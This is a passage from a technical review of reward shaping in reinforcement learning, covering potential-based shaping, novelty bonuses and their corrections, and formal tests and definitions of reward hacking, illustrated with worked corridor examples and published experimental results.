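| A summary that follows its own Markov process, such as a belief about something hidden | The same, with the summary counted as part of the state |
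| The learner's own table, policy or stored experience | A result about a much larger problem that includes the learner, not about the original task |
| The whole history, with no adequate summary | A result about histories, not about states |
| Information that arrived after the step | Nothing, if only one of the two terms uses it |

The last case can happen when a program stores past steps and learns from them again. If it recomputes the arrival term with a newer potential but keeps the old departure term, the two no longer match. If it recomputes both with the current potential, the result is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but only until the potential is next revised.

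The proof also concerns returns, and a learned table can still rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the state with two exits has a potential of 6 in odd-numbered episodes and 0 in even-numbered ones. The first exit is better by 2 in every episode. But a learner that happens to try the first exit only in odd episodes and the second only in even ones records 4 for the first and 8 for the second. If its choices were independent of the potential, the entries would average 7 and 5, which is the right order.

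Devlin and Kudenko's own experiment avoids this problem. A Q-learner had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state. In one version the potential was between 0 and 50. In the other it was between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which favours moving away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the learner found the 41-step route in both versions, but more slowly than without shaping.

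Devlin and Kudenko present this as the first published case of a learner converging under a shaping reward known never to converge. The potentials kept changing, but their averages were fixed, at 25 for every state in the first version and at half the distance to the goal in the second. The learner therefore received ordinary potential-based shaping on average, with noise added. In the first version, the noise had a standard deviation of about 20 on most steps, against a task reward of −1, which helps explain the slower learning. A potential that drifts or depends on the learner's behavior would be a harder test.

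They also tried random potentials in a two-learner game. The first learner chooses between a safe outcome worth 5 and a gamble in which both get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they do not. Without shaping, the pair learned to coordinate for the reward of 10 less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they coordinated more often, because the noise changed how they explored, and they never settled on the outcome worth −10.

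Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one has no equivalent starting table, because starting values cannot reflect later changes. Suppose the potential of state 3 rises from 6 to 10 during training. With a step size of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the next step from 2 to 3 leaves the entry for going right 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 higher than it would otherwise have been. The entry for going left does not change, so the designer can steer exploration during training. The effect fades as the learner finds that leaving state 3 now earns a lower shaping reward.

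### Turning any advice into a potential

Advice often comes as a reward for particular actions, which can be hard to express as a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the learner takes the action in the first state, moves to the second and takes it again, the added reward for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0 without discounting, so the encouragement disappears.

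Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), proposed learning the potential from the advice. Let A be the reward the expert would like to give. Alongside its Q-table, the learner keeps a second table Φ and updates it by SARSA's rule with −A as the reward:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β · [ −A + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

where β is a step size. The shaping reward is the difference between successive potentials, with the new one at arrival and the old one at departure. Once the second table settles, Φ(s, a) equals −A + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so F equals A on average. The learner gets the expert's reward, but in the form of a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that only the initial potential has to be added back when choosing actions, so a table that starts at zero needs no correction.

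They tested this with SARSA on a 20-by-20 grid with a reward only at the goal in the far corner. The advice was a reward of 1 for every attempt to go right or down. Adding this bonus directly made the learner worse over time, as it learned to collect the bonus without reaching the goal. With the learned potential, it learned much faster than without advice.

Their second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, with a small reward for pushing the cart in the direction in which the pole leans. The table shows how many steps the learner lasted on average in the final tenth of training, over 50 runs:

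| Added reward | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential itself | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding the advice directly to the reward did far less harm in the pole-balancing task than on the grid, because a learner that keeps the pole up to collect more bonuses is also doing the task.

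### The flaw

If F ends up equal to A, the learner is trained on R + A, which the method was meant to avoid.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error. At time t, the shaped Q-value differs from the task's Q-value by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), not the initial one. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first state and action of the whole training run. Anna Harutyunyan, first author of the 2015 paper, co-wrote the correction.

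In the corridor, suppose the advice is 3 for every step right and the learner has been walking right. Once the second table settles, its values in state 3 are −3 for right and −0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 3) = −5.13 for left, because going left leads to two more advised steps. The shaped Q-values are 10 + 3 = 13 for right and 8.1 + 5.13 = 13.23 for left. If the initial potential of zero is added back, left still has the higher value, so the learner turns around just before the goal. Adding back the current potential restores the original Q-values of 10 and 8.1.

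Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a four-cell grid, using SARSA with γ = 0.3 and advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The 2015 method never learned the best policy, even with more exploration, but it did when the current potential was added back. Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, which would not have exposed the problem.

But even with good advice, the corrected version learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Suppose both tables start at zero with step sizes of 0.5, and the learner takes an advised step from state 2 to state 3, with A = 1. The second table's entry for that step falls to −0.5. The shaping reward uses the old potential and is zero, so the Q-table does not change. When the learner next chooses in state 2, the advised action has a total of −0.5 and the other action has 0. The learner has subtracted the advice before receiving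 it through the shaping reward, and this lag continues for as long as the potential is still falling.

### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The Q-table learns from the task reward only. The second table learns from the advice as before, and the learner takes the action with the highest

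Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign is there because Φ holds the negated advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, where C is a number the designer chooses. From then on, the learner runs ordinary SARSA, starting from the Q-values it learned with the added reward, and it converges under the usual conditions.

Bad advice therefore delays learning without changing the final policy. Suppose the Q-table already holds the corridor's optimal values, but the advice favours left in state 3 by 4. The learner goes right once 4ξ is less than the action gap of 1.9, which happens in episode 28 with C = 50 and in episode 4 with C = 5.

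The experiments compared the three methods with SARSA without advice, on the four-cell grid, the 20-by-20 grid and a version of the cart-pole task:

| Method | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Learned potential, as proposed in 2015 | Did not learn the best policy | Faster on both larger tasks |
| Learned potential, corrected | Learned the best policy | Slower on the four-cell grid, no faster on the others |
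| PIES | Learned the best policy | Faster, though only slightly on the four-cell grid |

Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice only in the four-cell grid, where they set C to 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot match C to it in this way. A small C wastes good advice and a large C prolongs the damage from bad advice, so the results show PIES at its best in both cases.

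Bahrpeyma's review lists the 2015 method as having no guarantee that still holds. It classifies PIES as guidance rather than reward shaping because PIES doesn't change the reward.

### The learner's own values as the potential

Adamczyk and colleagues remove the need for an adviser by using the learner's own estimates. Their potential is

Φ(s) = η · max Q(s, a),

where Q is the current table and η sets the strength. It approximates the ideal potential V∗ and improves as the learner does. It is also automatically zero at terminal states, because the Q-values there are zero.

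Because this potential depends on the learner's table, the method needs a convergence proof of its own. The average target becomes

r − η · max Q(s, ·) + γ(1 + η) · max Q(s′, ·).

If two tables differ by at most D, the first maximum contributes a difference of up to |η|D and the second up to γ|1 + η|D. The contraction argument therefore works if |η| + γ|1 + η| is below 1, which means

−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

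The upper limit on η is about 0.053 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Within the allowed range, the table converges to Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) · η/(1 + η). All entries for a state shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. For positive η, however, the guarantee covers only weak shaping. At γ = 0.9, the final potential is always less than 5% of V∗.

The values can diverge when η exceeds this limit. In an example with two states, each state has a single action that always leads to the other. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, each application of the shaped Bellman operator flips the sign of the difference between the two states' values and increases its size by 9%.

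In many tasks, η can exceed this limit. On a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, where the limit is 0.11, Adamczyk and colleagues applied the shaped operator repeatedly until the table stopped changing. An η about three times the limit worked best, needing roughly 20% fewer applications than no shaping. This measures how fast the calculation converges when the transition probabilities are known, not how fast a learner explores.

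Part of the gain may come from what is effectively a larger step size. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simpler algorithm that learns one value per state, this shaping has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 1 + η and dividing the reward by 1 + η. With η = 0.3, the learner moves 30% further towards each target. A designer could get that speed-up by increasing the step size directly, without changing the reward.

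They also tested the method with neural networks on 40 Atari video games, at γ = 0.99. It improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. For each game they reported the result for the best of six values of η, which overstates the method's benefit. An η of about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit, did best across all games.

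## What if the added reward depends on what the learner has already seen?

A novelty bonus is an extra reward for doing something the learner has rarely done before. Designers can add one without knowledge of the task, so they use it when they cannot say in advance what counts as progress. Researchers call rewards of this kind intrinsic motivation. The bonus can get a learner to explore, but it can also keep the learner exploring when it should be doing the task.

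### A bonus that shrinks with every visit

The standard tabular version counts how often the learner has taken action a in state s and adds

F = β/√N(s, a),

where N is the count, including the present visit, and β sets the size. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the square root to statistics. The error in an average of N samples shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the learner's estimates are least certain. With β = 1 it fades like this:

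| Visit | Bonus on that visit | Average of all bonuses so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last column matters for Q-learning with a step size of 1/n, because each entry still includes the large early bonuses. After many visits, each entry contains about twice the current bonus.

Strehl and Littman designed this bonus in 2008 for a learner that estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a bound on the number of steps on which that learner's policy is clearly worse than optimal. The bound grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. The guarantee also needs a large β, for which *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) gives the formula

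β = √(ln(2 · states · actions · m/δ)/2)/(1 − γ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and m is a constant of the algorithm. For the corridor's six state-action pairs, with γ = 0.9, m = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 22. If task rewards are at most 1, the bonus is then larger than any task reward for the first 500 visits.

A planning learner adds the current bonus each time it plans, so a rarely tried action looks better than a familiar one. A Q-learner receives the bonus only after it acts, so the familiar action can look better instead. Suppose the table starts at zero and the learner's first move in state 1 is left, into the wall. Q(1, left) rises above zero while Q(1, right) stays at zero, so a greedy learner keeps walking into the wall. Random actions or higher starting values prevent this.

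The bonus depends on the counts, so the same state, action and next state can earn different amounts at different times. In the corridor, the step from state 2 to state 3 earns 1 the first time and 0.71 the second. Adding the counts to the state would restore the Markov condition, but if each of the six counts ran only to 100, the table would need about three trillion states. The counts never fall, so while they are still rising the learner would never see the same enlarged state twice, and a table would be useless.

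### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that last

If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, each count goes to infinity and each bonus goes to zero. Q-learning then converges to the optimal Q-values for R, as it does with any added reward that fades to zero.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a constant per-step bonus above 1.11 stops the learner from finishing. A count-based bonus with β = 10 takes 81 visits to fall to that level. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.10, and the same bonus takes 9,801 visits to reach it.

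Some bonuses never fade. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one in Dyna-Q+, which combines Q-learning with practice on a learned model. The bonus is proportional to the square root of the time since the learner last tried the action. If the factor is 0.1, the bonus for going left in state 1 outgrows the action gap of 0.81 after about 66 steps, so the learner keeps going back to check the wall. This is useful if the wall might disappear, but otherwise it wastes steps.

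A bonus for surprise can last because some outcomes stay unpredictable. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained an ε-greedy Q-learner on eight states in a row, S0 to S7, with a task reward only at S7. The learner could go left, go right or "watch TV", which in S1 or S2 moved it to one of those two states at random. Its bonus was η/2 times the distance between the next state a simple model predicted and the actual one.

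The model predicted all the other steps correctly after seeing them once, so their bonuses fell to zero. It mispredicted the TV half the time, however long the learner watched, so watching gave an average bonus of η/4 per step. With η at 4 or more, the learner reliably settled on watching TV and collected almost no task reward. A count-based bonus would have faded at the TV, as it does everywhere else.

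### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called potential-based intrinsic motivation in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The learner can receive any bonus during an episode, and all of it is subtracted on the last step. The amount subtracted for each bonus is larger than the original by a factor of 1/γ for every step in between, so that the two cancel after discounting.

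In a second paper, Forbes and colleagues extended it to generalised reward matching, in which the designer chooses when to take each bonus back. If m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the learner repays at step t, the corrected bonus is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) · γ^(i − t) · Fᵢ,

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t. The best policy stays the same under two conditions:

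1. The learner repays every bonus in full before the episode ends, and never before receiving it.
2. No bonus depends on actions the learner takes later. This excludes "empowerment" bonuses, which score a state by how much the learner's future actions could influence what happens.

Suppose the learner walks from state 1 to G with γ = 0.9 and receives bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for its three steps, as if it were taking them for the 1st, 4th and 25th time.

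| Step | Bonus | Repaid at the end | Repaid one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1/0.9 = −0.61 |
| 3 to G | 0.2 | −1/0.81 − 0.5/0.9 = −1.79 | −0.5/0.9 = −0.56 |
| Discounted total | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus of 0.2 on the last step has no later step to cancel it, so the learner repays it at once.

Under the first scheme, a learner in state 3 has 1.79 subtracted from its return whichever action it takes next. Finishing gives 10 − 1.79 = 8.21. Going left, coming back and then finishing gives 8.1 − 1.79 = 6.31, because any bonuses from the detour also cancel. The action gap is still 1.9.

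Taking back the bonuses at the end of an episode works only if the episode ends. In a corridor without a time limit, a learner that goes back and forth forever keeps every bonus. Taking each bonus back after a fixed number of steps prevents this.

A Q-table adds another difficulty, because it does not record how much will be deducted at the end of the episode. Suppose every step in the corridor has a bonus of 1, a final deduction cancels the bonuses, and the learner has been walking straight to G. Then Q(3, right) is 10 − 2.35 = 7.65, which includes the deduction for a three-step episode. The target for going left is 8.1, because it adds two more bonuses but still assumes the same deduction. The greedy learner therefore turns round before the goal, although the theorem correctly rules this out for a learner that tracks the deduction.

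With repayment one step later, the values are 8.89 for right and 6.99 for left, so the gap is still 1.9 in favour of right. Subtracting the average bonus from every bonus before applying the correction also helps, and here it would reduce each bonus to zero. Forbes and colleagues recommend this "normalised" version because steady positive bonuses followed by one large repayment can at first teach the learner that states near the end of an episode are bad.

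### The gridworld runs

Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections on DoorKey-8×8, the task with a key, a door and a goal, using neural networks trained with PPO. Their bonus was α/n, where n was the number of visits to the same position in the current episode. The count restarted every episode, so the bonus never faded over training. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where fewer is better.

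| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Uncorrected bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 37.1 | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
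| Repaid after 1 step | 36.2 | Did not learn | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

In the last two columns, the uncorrected bonus got the learner to the goal, but by a route more than 20 steps too long. A calculation by Forbes and colleagues explains the difference between the settings. The goal has a reward of 1, so a learner about to reach it loses 1 − γ by waiting a step. If it has already counted n visits to its position, it also gains α/(n + 1) by waiting. In the first setting, waiting loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025, so the loss is always larger. In the last setting, waiting loses 0.005 and gains 0.0125 the first time, and the gain stays larger than the loss until n reaches 4.

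The figures appear to come from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. This matters most for repayment after one step, which failed in one setting and gave the shortest episodes in the next.

Forbes and colleagues also trained tabular Q-learners, ten per method, on a grid with a cliff. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 100, falling gave −100 and ended the episode, and every other step gave −1. Their bonus came from random network distillation, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network. The prediction error is high in unfamiliar states and falls as the learner revisits them.

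This task is easy enough that the bonus could only hinder learning. Q-learning found the best policy after about 500 episodes without the bonus. With the uncorrected bonus, the learner took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. In the final test, only Q-learning without a bonus and the two versions that offset each bonus one step later reached the best return of 88 in every run. The other corrected versions sometimes took longer routes, even though the theorem covers them.

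### Correcting each bonus from the learner's own estimates

Generalised reward matching cancels the bonus for every action, even when the bonus does no harm. For example, a shaping reward equal to the task reward doubles every Q-value and leaves the best policy unchanged, but generalised reward matching would still cancel all of it. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) change a bonus only if it would alter which actions look best.

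Their learner keeps separate value estimates for the task reward (E) and the bonus (I), both for its current policy. After each step it computes

slack = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F.

If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q_E < V_E) and the slack is not positive, the program lowers the bonus until the action's total value is just below the policy's. If the action is at least as good for the task and the slack is positive, the program raises the bonus until the two totals are equal. Otherwise the bonus does not change.

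For example, a learner in state 3 of the corridor currently goes right, and the only bonus is 3 for going left there. V_E is 10 and Q_E for left is 8.1, so the action gap is 1.9 and the slack is 1.9 − 3 = −1.1. The program cuts the bonus to just under 1.9, which brings the total for left to just below 10. It would not have changed a bonus of 1.

The rule doesn't require the episode to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. But it compares actions with the current policy rather than the best one, and this can leave a tie. Suppose the same learner has been going back and forth for the bonus of 3. Going back and forth has a task value of 0, and its bonuses are worth 3/(1 − 0.81) = 15.79. Going right is worth 10, so the program adds 5.79 to it, which makes the two options equal and gives the learner no reason to switch.

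Forbes and colleagues therefore assume that, once training converges, the learner does not stay with an "unstable" policy. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state would be no worse while the learner follows the old policy, and strictly better once it follows the new one. Going back and forth is unstable because once the learner goes right, the program cuts the bonus for going left. Occasional exploration should then be enough to make the learner switch. The proof shows that a policy the learner settles on is optimal for the task, but it does not show that the learner settles, which is uncertain when the reward depends on the learner's own estimates.

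They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player earns no points until it has completed a long series of moves. All the learners were neural networks trained with the bonus from random network distillation.

- **Repayment at the end** never earned any points. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the repayment for an early bonus is then about 10¹⁹ times the bonus. The learner settled on standing still.
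- **Repayment after one step** did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus, with or without normalisation (p = 0.009 and 0.031).
- **PIES**, here applied as a bonus that shrinks to zero by the middle of training, did well at first. Its score fell as the bonus ran out and never recovered.
- **The new method** had a higher average score than the uncorrected bonus in all three versions tested. The difference was significant only for a version that phased the correction in gradually, because the value estimates are poor early in training (p = 0.038).

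That last result is weak, since a p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after correcting for the three versions tested. The evidence that the new method beats the earlier repairs is much stronger. All three versions did better than PIES, with p-values below 0.0001 over 20 runs each.

### Treating the learner's knowledge as part of the state

Bahrpeyma distinguishes a reward rule that changes during training from a fixed rule whose input changes. Lidayan and colleagues turn the first kind into the second by including everything the learner has observed in the state. A novelty bonus is then an ordinary function of the state. A policy in this larger problem is a whole learning algorithm, because it chooses actions based on everything observed so far.

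The best learning algorithm is then the one with the highest expected return over the range of tasks it might face, including the reward it loses while learning. In one example, a caterpillar can eat where it is for a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of providing 150 per step, and each trip subtracts 5 from the reward. With γ = 0.95, staying is worth 420, moving to the bush for good is worth 280, and moving but returning if the bush is empty is worth 600. Q-learning does not account for the value of finding out whether the bush has food, and a well-chosen novelty bonus can make up for that.

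The theorem for potential-based shaping holds exactly in the larger problem. If Φ depends on everything observed so far, adding γΦ(next) − Φ(present) leaves the best learning algorithms unchanged, and no other form of added reward is guaranteed to do so. This helps a designer who is training a program to be a good learner. Lidayan and colleagues trained a program to choose between two levers, one that gives a reward 10% of the time and one that gives it 90% of the time, with ten pulls in all. They counted the pulls of whichever lever gave a reward first. Using this count as a potential sped up training, and the program still found the best strategy. Adding the count directly as a reward made the program stick with whichever lever happened to succeed first.

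Ordinary Q-learning searches for the best policy in one task, not for the best learning algorithm, and in that setting the result is only approximate. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any chosen margin, there is a point after which a learner that reaches the best policy for the shaped reward performs within that margin of the best policy for the task. The theorem does not establish when that point comes. The result holds because shaping changes an episode's return only through the potential at the episode's start and end. A bounded potential that never falls must eventually almost stop rising, so no policy can gain much by raising it.

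It also assumes that all episodes are equally long. Suppose the potential is the number of distinct corridor cells the learner has ever visited. Once it has visited all four, every step adds a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. If episodes are equally long, these penalties add up to the same total for every policy. Otherwise, shorter episodes collect fewer of them, so the learner could come to prefer falling into a pit to end the episode. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add all the shaping rewards that the remaining steps would have brought when an episode ends early.

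They object to cancelling novelty bonuses at the end of an episode, because what the learner found out is still useful in the next one. Their potential therefore carries over between episodes, but they lose the exact guarantee for the policy. Forbes and colleagues keep that guarantee by cancelling the bonus within each episode.

In the TV example, Lidayan and colleagues replaced the surprise bonus with two potentials. One gave each state a fixed novelty score. The other was the prediction model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of steps, smoothed over time. Watching TV could not keep raising this second potential. Over 20 runs, the Q-learner found the reward at S7 sooner than it did without a bonus, and it did not get stuck at the TV. Lidayan and colleagues chose the novelty scores and the set of steps by hand for this small task, and they describe converting a bonus into this form as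 a manual process.

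## How can a changed reward be checked?

If the problem is small, a designer can check a shaping reward by calculation before training. The designer can also test the learner afterwards. The calculation uses the converse of the potential theorem, which is that only a shaping reward that comes from a potential is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every task.

### Solving for the potential

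Every possible step from a state s to a next state s′ gives one equation,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The designer knows F and solves for the potentials, with the potential of every terminal state fixed at zero. F is potential-based if one set of potentials satisfies all the equations. The equations are linear, and the designer needs only a map of the possible steps to set them up, not the task reward or the transition probabilities.

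The corridor has six possible steps and three unknown potentials. Take the bonus of c for every step right, with γ = 0.9. The three steps right determine the potentials:

- From 3 to G, c = 0 − Φ(3), so Φ(3) = −c.
- From 2 to 3, c = 0.9 × (−c) − Φ(2), so Φ(2) = −1.9c.
- From 1 to 2, c = 0.9 × (−1.9c) − Φ(1), so Φ(1) = −2.71c.

The bonus for the step from 3 back to 2 should then be 0.9 × (−1.9c) + c = −0.71c, but it is 0. No potential fits all six steps, so the bonus is not potential-based.

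Jenner and colleagues prove that F comes from a bounded potential exactly when all infinite paths from the same state give the same discounted total of F. They also give a quicker test that compares two-step paths with the same start and end. Going from state 2 to state 3 and back gives c, while going from state 2 to state 1 and back gives 0.9c, so the bonus fails this test too.

Passing the quick test proves that F is potential-based only if any two steps from a state can be followed by steps to a common state. The corridor does not meet this condition, because a learner that has entered G can never meet one that went left. For example, a bonus of b for every step passes the quick test, since each two-step path being compared collects 1.9b, but it still keeps the learner from finishing if b is greater than 1.11.

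### Comparing the leftover with the action gap

The failed equations also show how large a bonus can be before it does harm. Split F into the part that comes from Φ and a leftover. The first part changes no action gap, so only the leftover can change the best policy. For the bonus of c, the leftover is zero on every step right, and on the steps left it is:

| Step | Value required by Φ | Actual F | Leftover | Action gap under R | Gap closes at |
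|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | −0.71c | 0 | 0.71c | 1.9 | c = 2.68 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.54c | 0 | 0.54c | 1.71 | c = 3.17 |
| 1 to 1 (wall) | 0.27c | 0 | −0.27c | 0.81 | Never |

The gap in state 3 closes first, at the same threshold of about 2.68 that came from comparing round trips.

In general, **a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged as long as it doesn't close an action gap in any state**. To check this, the designer chooses Φ so that the leftover is zero for the best action in every state. Φ(s) is then the negative of the discounted shaping reward that the best policy collects from s onwards. The best policy stays the same if the average leftover for every other action is smaller than that action's gap. If the two are equal, the action ties with the best one.

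This rule explains some earlier results. A bonus of 1 for only the step from state 2 to state 3 leaves 0.9 on the step back, so the gap in state 3 shrank from 1.9 to 1. A bonus of b for every step leaves 1.71b, 1.54b and 0.73b on the leftward steps from states 3, 2 and 1, and all three gaps close at b = 1.11.

The table shows when the best policy first changes, but not what the new best policy is. At c = 4, the leftover in state 2 is larger than the original gap there, yet right is still the best action in that state. At this value of c, the learner already turns round in state 3, which changes the values of both actions in state 2.

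Checking the gaps requires solving the task, and a designer who can do that has little need for a learner. The rule is therefore most useful on a small version of the task, or when the designer can estimate the smallest gap.

### Keeping the best policy or the order of all policies

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general form of the gap rule. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R exactly when there is a function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

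average of [ R₂ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality only for the actions that are best under R. Here Ψ(s) is the value of state s under the new reward. Setting R₂ = R + F and Ψ = V∗ − Φ turns this condition into the rule about leftovers and gaps.

They also work out which changes to a reward preserve other things computed from it, but leave the order of all policies, from best to worst, to future work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a later proof that two rewards give the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and changes that don't change each action's expected reward.

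| Change to the reward | Optimal Q-values | Softmax policy at a fixed temperature | Optimal policies | Order of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of every action unchanged | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Shifted by −Φ(s) | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Multiplied | Changed | Same | Same |
| Any other change that closes no action gap | Changed | Changed | Same | Changed |

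The first row holds only for the transition probabilities the designer assumed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that if the probabilities change for some action, such a reward can give that action any expected value.

The last row matters when training stops before the learner has found the best policy. An example is the corridor bonus with c = 2, which is below the threshold, and two policies that start in state 1. The hesitant policy goes right only 30% of the time in state 1 but always goes right in states 2 and 3. The other policy goes to state 3 and then alternates between states 2 and 3 forever.

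| Policy | Return under R | Return under R + F |
|---|---|---|
| Direct walk | 8.1 | 13.52 |
| Hesitant | 6.57 | 10.96 |
| Back and forth | 0 | 11.47 |

The direct walk is best under both rewards. But a learner that switched from the hesitant policy to going back and forth would raise its shaped return but lower its task return from 6.57 to 0.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, base their definition on such reversals. Two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

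J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. By this definition, R and R + F are hackable at c = 2, although their best policy is the same.

The main theorem of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they put all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Together with the result on policy order, it implies that almost every shaping reward that is not potential-based reverses the order of some pair of policies. The corridor bonus does so for every c above zero.

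The proof uses a policy's visit counts, which are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the visit count times the expected reward, so it is a linear function of the counts. In the corridor, the counts can vary in three independent directions, one for each state with a choice of actions. If a policy takes every action with positive probability in every state, any small enough change to its counts within this three-dimensional space gives the counts of another such policy.

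Each reward has one direction in which the return rises fastest. If this direction differs between two rewards, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the rewards put the old and new policies in opposite order. Two rewards with the same direction give all policies the same ranking.

Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also contain solid regions.

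### What changes with fewer policies

A finite set of policies has no solid region, so the theorem does not apply to it. The corridor has eight deterministic policies. From state 1, the direct walk has a return of 8.1 + 2.71c under the shaped reward. Every other deterministic policy has a task return of zero. The best of these under the shaped reward goes back and forth between states 2 and 3 and has a return of 5.74c. A reversal therefore requires 5.74c > 8.1 + 2.71c, which again gives c > 2.68.

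Some reversals reappear when the agent explores. With ε = 0.1, a policy that prefers left only in state 1 has a task return of 2.66, and one that prefers left only in state 3 has 1.67. The second policy collects far more bonuses, so it ranks higher under the changed reward when c is above about 0.24.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues also give an example of a cleaning robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each room is worth 1. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen doesn't reverse any comparison between sets of rooms. A reward for the attic alone ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the true order because those rooms are worth 2 together. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here if their combined worth is less than that of any single room it includes.

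They state that for any reward and any finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts, there is a second reward that is unhackable with the first, ranks the policies differently and does not treat them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a second reward can only agree with the first, reverse it or treat the policies as equal. A designer cannot use even the corrected theorem to determine whether a particular F is safe.

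The same paper proves a similar theorem for simulator errors. If the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong, it may rank two policies in the opposite order from reality, even when the reward is right. This can also happen for some finite sets of policies. A designer who checks F in a simulator therefore has to check the simulator too.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. Two rewards are hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the learner will never try either policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the best one for the repaired reward and a reference policy. For a shaping reward, the natural reference is a policy trained without shaping.

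### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A yes-or-no test cannot show how much two rewards differ, and subtracting one from the other is misleading, because a large potential makes a large difference without changing the order of any policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore remove the potential first. Their distance, EPIC, replaces each reward with

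R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

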